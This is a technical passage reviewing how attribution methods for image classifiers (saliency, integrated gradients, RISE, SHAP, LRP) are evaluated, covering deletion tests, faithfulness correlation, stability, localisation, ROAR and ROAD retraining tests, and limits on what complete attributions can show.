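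Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Saliency on ResNet50 scored 0.18 in the study by Muzellec and colleagues and 0.396 in the one by Møller and colleagues, who say they used the same variant of the measure. That difference is larger than the gap between RISE and integrated gradients on this network.

Møller and colleagues also retested FORGrad, the method that filters high frequencies out of the gradient. It raised saliency's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and integrated gradients' from 0.374 to 0.407, well short of Ra-NEM's 0.607. They label all of these as ResNet50 results, but the two unfiltered scores equal the averages over all four networks. The 0.607 is Ra-NEM's score on ResNet50 alone, and its four-network average is 0.494, so the gap in their table seems overstated.

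*Playing the Network Backward* measures faithfulness by pixel flipping, which is similar to deletion, over the first 20% of the flips. SmoothGrad scored 7.02 and KernelSHAP 7.50, where lower is better, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than both, at 6.64. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. KernelSHAP was at a disadvantage because it gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so the order in which they are flipped is arbitrary. Still, this is a second case in which a gradient method outperformed a sampling method on a vision transformer.

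### Tests that resemble the methods

Insertion and deletion tests run the classifier on partly hidden images, as sampling methods do. When a deletion test removes whole regions, its first step measures exactly the occlusion score of the first region removed. Later steps record the classifier's outputs for other coalitions of regions, which Shapley sampling may also have drawn.

When a classifier reacts to the mask itself, a deletion test favors sampling methods that use the same mask. Suppose blacking out a patch of grass makes ResNet-50 predict "crossword puzzle". A sampling method that uses black will give the grass a high score, and a deletion test that blacks out the grass will also lower the original class's score. Both results include the reaction to the black patch, so their agreement shows that the attribution map predicts the output on blacked-out images, but not whether the grass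 mattered in the intact photograph.

Integrated gradients can have a similar advantage when its baseline matches the fill used in the deletion test, as in the tests by Schut and colleagues. The results on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer show that sampling methods don't always do better, even though they resemble the test.

### Faithfulness correlation and its noise

Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which depends on more than the order of the scores. It is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between the sum of a set's attributions and the fall in the classifier's output when that set is hidden. The study used 20 sets of 224 pixels per image.

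Across all methods and networks, the average correlation ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. The researchers ranked the 11 methods that work on every network and found that the rankings were no more consistent than chance (p = 0.57). On single images, the correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.22 to 0.25. This is close to the 0.23 (1/√19) expected for 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, so the results look like chance.

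One probable reason is that the sets are small, since hiding 224 scattered pixels changes less than half a percent of a standard image. On a similar measure in the study by Muzellec and colleagues, saliency scored 0.40 on ResNet50, compared with −0.006 here.

Taking absolute values is another problem. Suppose a classifier is additive, and half the pixels each add 1 to the score while the other half each subtract 1. An exact attribution map would predict every change in output. Once the signs are removed, every pixel has an attribution of 1 and every set of 224 pixels has the same total, so the totals can no longer predict how the output changes.

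Some of the results may come from far fewer images than the stated 1,000. If the correlations were purely random, averages over 1,000 images would typically lie about 0.007 from zero. The 90 published averages typically lie 0.031 from zero, as expected with about 56 images. Reusing the same random sets for every image might also cause this wider spread. However, on three of the eight networks, all 33 scores for a separate localisation test are even hundredths, such as 0.62 and 0.64. This pattern would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 images but is unavoidable with 50, because each image then adds 0.02 to the score.

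A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, hides 448 pixels at a time. Saliency averaged 0.14, RISE 0.11 and integrated gradients 0.05. The differences between methods were just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055). With only eight networks, the test could easily miss a real difference.

### Stability

Max-sensitivity measures how much an attribution map changes when the image changes slightly. It is the largest difference between the original map and the maps for several altered copies of the image. Nishankar and colleagues used three copies per image and found that RISE had the best average rank, but its advantage was statistically reliable only over GradientSHAP and LIME. Møller and colleagues used the average change instead of the largest and found RISE much more stable than integrated gradients or saliency.

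SmoothGrad was nearly as stable as RISE. It was more stable on three of the eight networks, including ResNet-50, where it scored 0.24 and RISE scored 0.33 (lower is more stable). Much of RISE's advantage over integrated gradients may therefore come from averaging, which gradient methods can also use.

RISE may also look stable because its scores include a large constant. In the sheep example, RISE gave the head, body and grass 7.25, 6.5 and 5, although a feature with no effect would still get 4.75. Suppose a slight change to the photograph moves the scores to 7.0, 6.7 and 5.1. This is a change of 3% relative to the overall size of the scores, but 11% if 4.75 is first subtracted from each score.

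The rescaling that Nishankar and colleagues describe should remove this constant, since it sets the lowest score in each map to zero. But their results for sparseness, a measure of how concentrated the scores are, suggest the constant was still there. RISE's sparseness was between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 means every pixel has the same score. A map that runs smoothly from 0 to 1 would normally have a much higher sparseness.

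The study used a fixed random seed for RISE. If the software applied the same masks to the original image and its altered copies, most of the sampling error would be the same in every map and cancel in the comparison. The result would then measure how RISE responds to changes in the image, but not how much its map would change with new masks.

Coarse maps are often stable simply because they contain little detail that could change. A map with the same value everywhere would have a sensitivity of zero. Attention rollout, which traces a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, is an extreme case. Its sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was only 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and located the object hardly better than chance.

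Coarseness alone does not make attributions stable. LIME uses superpixels but was the least stable of the six methods from this study in the main table, and KernelSHAP on 80 superpixels was less stable than SmoothGrad. Sampling error probably contributes to the instability, and a small change to the image can also move the superpixel boundaries if the software redraws them.

A few images can dominate these averages. VarGrad's average sensitivity on the Swin transformer was 73.5, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to a handful of images with extreme values. The software implementation also affects the scores. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the coarse feature maps in one of a network's last layers, scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main test. When the researchers reran it on 100 images with a simpler implementation, it scored 0.27.

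Anani and colleagues used certified attributions in 2025 to account for the worst possible change to an image, which testing a few altered copies cannot reveal. They mark the highest-scoring pixels on many noisy copies of the image and keep the pixels marked in a clear majority of them. This gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter the result for those pixels. LRP and RISE did best among the 12 methods they compared.

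The guarantee applies to the majority map, not the original attribution. Obtaining it also multiplies the computation, because the attribution method must run on every noisy copy. With 100 copies, RISE at 8,000 masks would need 800,000 evaluations, while a method that uses one backward pass per map would need 100 backward passes.

### Localisation and the pointing game

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. Nishankar and colleagues counted a hit if that pixel fell anywhere in the smallest rectangle around the object. These rectangles covered 59% of the image on average, so a random pixel would score about 0.59. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored 0.92 or more, so the test does little to distinguish them. Averaged over the eight networks, integrated gradients scored 0.77 and RISE 0.78.

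The researchers repeated the comparison with exact object outlines, scoring each method by the share of its total attribution that fell on the object. A uniform map would score 0.18, and no method scored above 0.60. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had perfect pointing-game scores, it placed only 51% to 60% of its attribution on the object. This second test would compare the two families better, but it left out integrated gradients and every sampling method.

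*Playing the Network Backward* also scored the pointing game with exact object outlines. Saliency on ViT-B/16 scored 0.36 with these outlines, compared with 0.65 with the rectangles used by Nishankar and colleagues. KernelSHAP had the highest score, 0.961, but this is partly an artefact of its superpixels. With 80 superpixels, each contains about 627 pixels. All the pixels in the top superpixel tie for the highest score, and the test counted a hit if any of them fell on the object. When the researchers drew one pixel at random from the top superpixel, KernelSHAP lost its lead. When methods were scored by the share of attribution on the object, KernelSHAP scored 0.57, SmoothGrad 0.52 and LRP 0.64.

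Even a perfect localisation test would not measure faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. *Playing the Network Backward* compares two settings of one of its methods on the same classifier, the standard settings and sharper ones chosen for localisation. The sharper settings raised the share of attribution on the object from 0.51 to 0.71, but the map predicted the classifier's behaviour less well, with the pixel-flipping score worsening from 6.97 to 7.48. Sensitivity rose from 0.17 to 0.73.

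Localisation rankings also change from network to network. Nishankar and colleagues compared the methods' pointing-game rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the newest designs. A method that locates objects well on ResNet-50 may therefore do poorly on another network.

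Prabhakaran and colleagues compared three methods by showing 43 participants only the highest-scoring part of each photograph and asking them to name the object. Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 85.6% with ShapBPT. But when they saw the whole photograph and chose the best explanation, they picked MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM least often, in 15.2%. Neither task tests faithfulness, because people may recognise an object from parts that the classifier ignores.

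### Retraining after removal

One way to reduce the effect of unfamiliar masked images is to retrain the classifier on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, ROAR (remove and retrain), in 2019:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 50%, with a constant.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
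4. Measure its accuracy, and repeat for other percentages.

A larger drop in accuracy means that the method found more useful pixels. The new network is trained on masked images, so a drop is more likely to come from lost information than from unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues found that saliency and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, while VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad did much better.

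However, the new network may use different evidence from the original classifier. If the original classifier recognises sheep only by their heads, a perfect attribution map leads to the removal of every head. The new network can then learn to recognise the fleece and stay accurate, so the map gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, not which information the original classifier used. The new network can also learn from the outlines of the removed regions.

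Testing sampling methods this way takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At the speeds Møller and colleagues measured on ResNet50, computing saliency maps for all of them would take about two and a half hours, and computing RISE maps would take about 137 days. Retraining takes more time. Jain and colleagues needed 20 hours on four GPUs to train one ResNet-50. At that rate, retraining for five removal percentages would take 100 hours for each attribution method.

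ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so a pixel between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.8 would become roughly 0.6. If removed pixels are adjacent, it solves a set of linear equations to find all their values together. Filling pixels this way makes the edge of the removed region harder to see, so the classifier can infer less about the class from the region's shape.

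The fill also changes which maps score well. If a map scatters its top pixels, their neighbours remain visible and averaging them can restore much of the original content, so scattered maps should lose some of the advantage they have with a constant fill. For a large connected region, the fill is a smooth blur, which may still differ from the images the classifier was trained on.

### What a complete attribution leaves open

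In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for some common questions about a model's behaviour, any conclusion drawn from the attributions of a complete and linear method can be no better than a guess. A method is linear if adding two models adds their attributions. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The idea is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a photograph contains 1 unit of wool, the baseline contains none, and four classifiers respond to the amount of wool as follows, with straight lines between the values shown:

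| Classifier | No wool | 0.5 units | 1 unit (the photograph) | 1.2 units | Attribution | Derivative at the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −4 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the photograph's score minus the baseline's. The wool therefore gets an attribution of 1 for classifiers A, B and C, although a little more wool raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Adding other features to the model, each with a separate effect, would not change the wool's Shapley value or its integrated gradients attribution.

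Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the classifier is A or B. The attribution is 1 in both cases, so any rule based on it answers "A" with the same probability p in both. The rule is right with probability p when the classifier is A and 1 − p when it is B, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to any class of models rich enough to contain such alternatives, which includes ordinary neural networks.

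In Classifier D, the wool gets an attribution of zero even though the classifier's score depends strongly on it. An auditor therefore can't treat an attribution of zero from SHAP or integrated gradients as proof that the model ignores a feature. Taking more samples or integration steps does not help, because the attributions in the table are already exact.

Methods that don't satisfy completeness can have the same problem. Occlusion is generally not complete, but in this example it gives the same scores as the attribution column because it also compares only the photograph and the baseline. Saliency distinguishes the four classifiers and correctly predicts the effect of a small change in wool, but it gives C a score of 0 because of saturation.

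One defence of Shapley values is that they are meant to describe the effect of replacing features with a baseline, not to predict small changes. In the table, the attribution gives the effect of replacement exactly. This defence works when features act separately but can fail when they interact. In the three-pixel network, the first pixel had a Shapley value of 0.95, yet blackening it raised the class score by 2.5.

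The theorem also concerns only the worst case. It shows that misleading examples exist, not that trained image classifiers often behave like B or D. On photographs, rankings from integrated gradients predict the effect of revealing pixels better than random rankings do, as the ladybird test by Henry and colleagues illustrated. But this does not show that the same maps predict what happens when a visible feature changes slightly.

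Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To distinguish A, B and C, a user could run the classifier once more with 1.2 units of wool. With a photograph, the user could edit the feature in question and compare the outputs. This takes few runs for one feature, but checking thousands of features, with several possible edits to each, would again take many runs.
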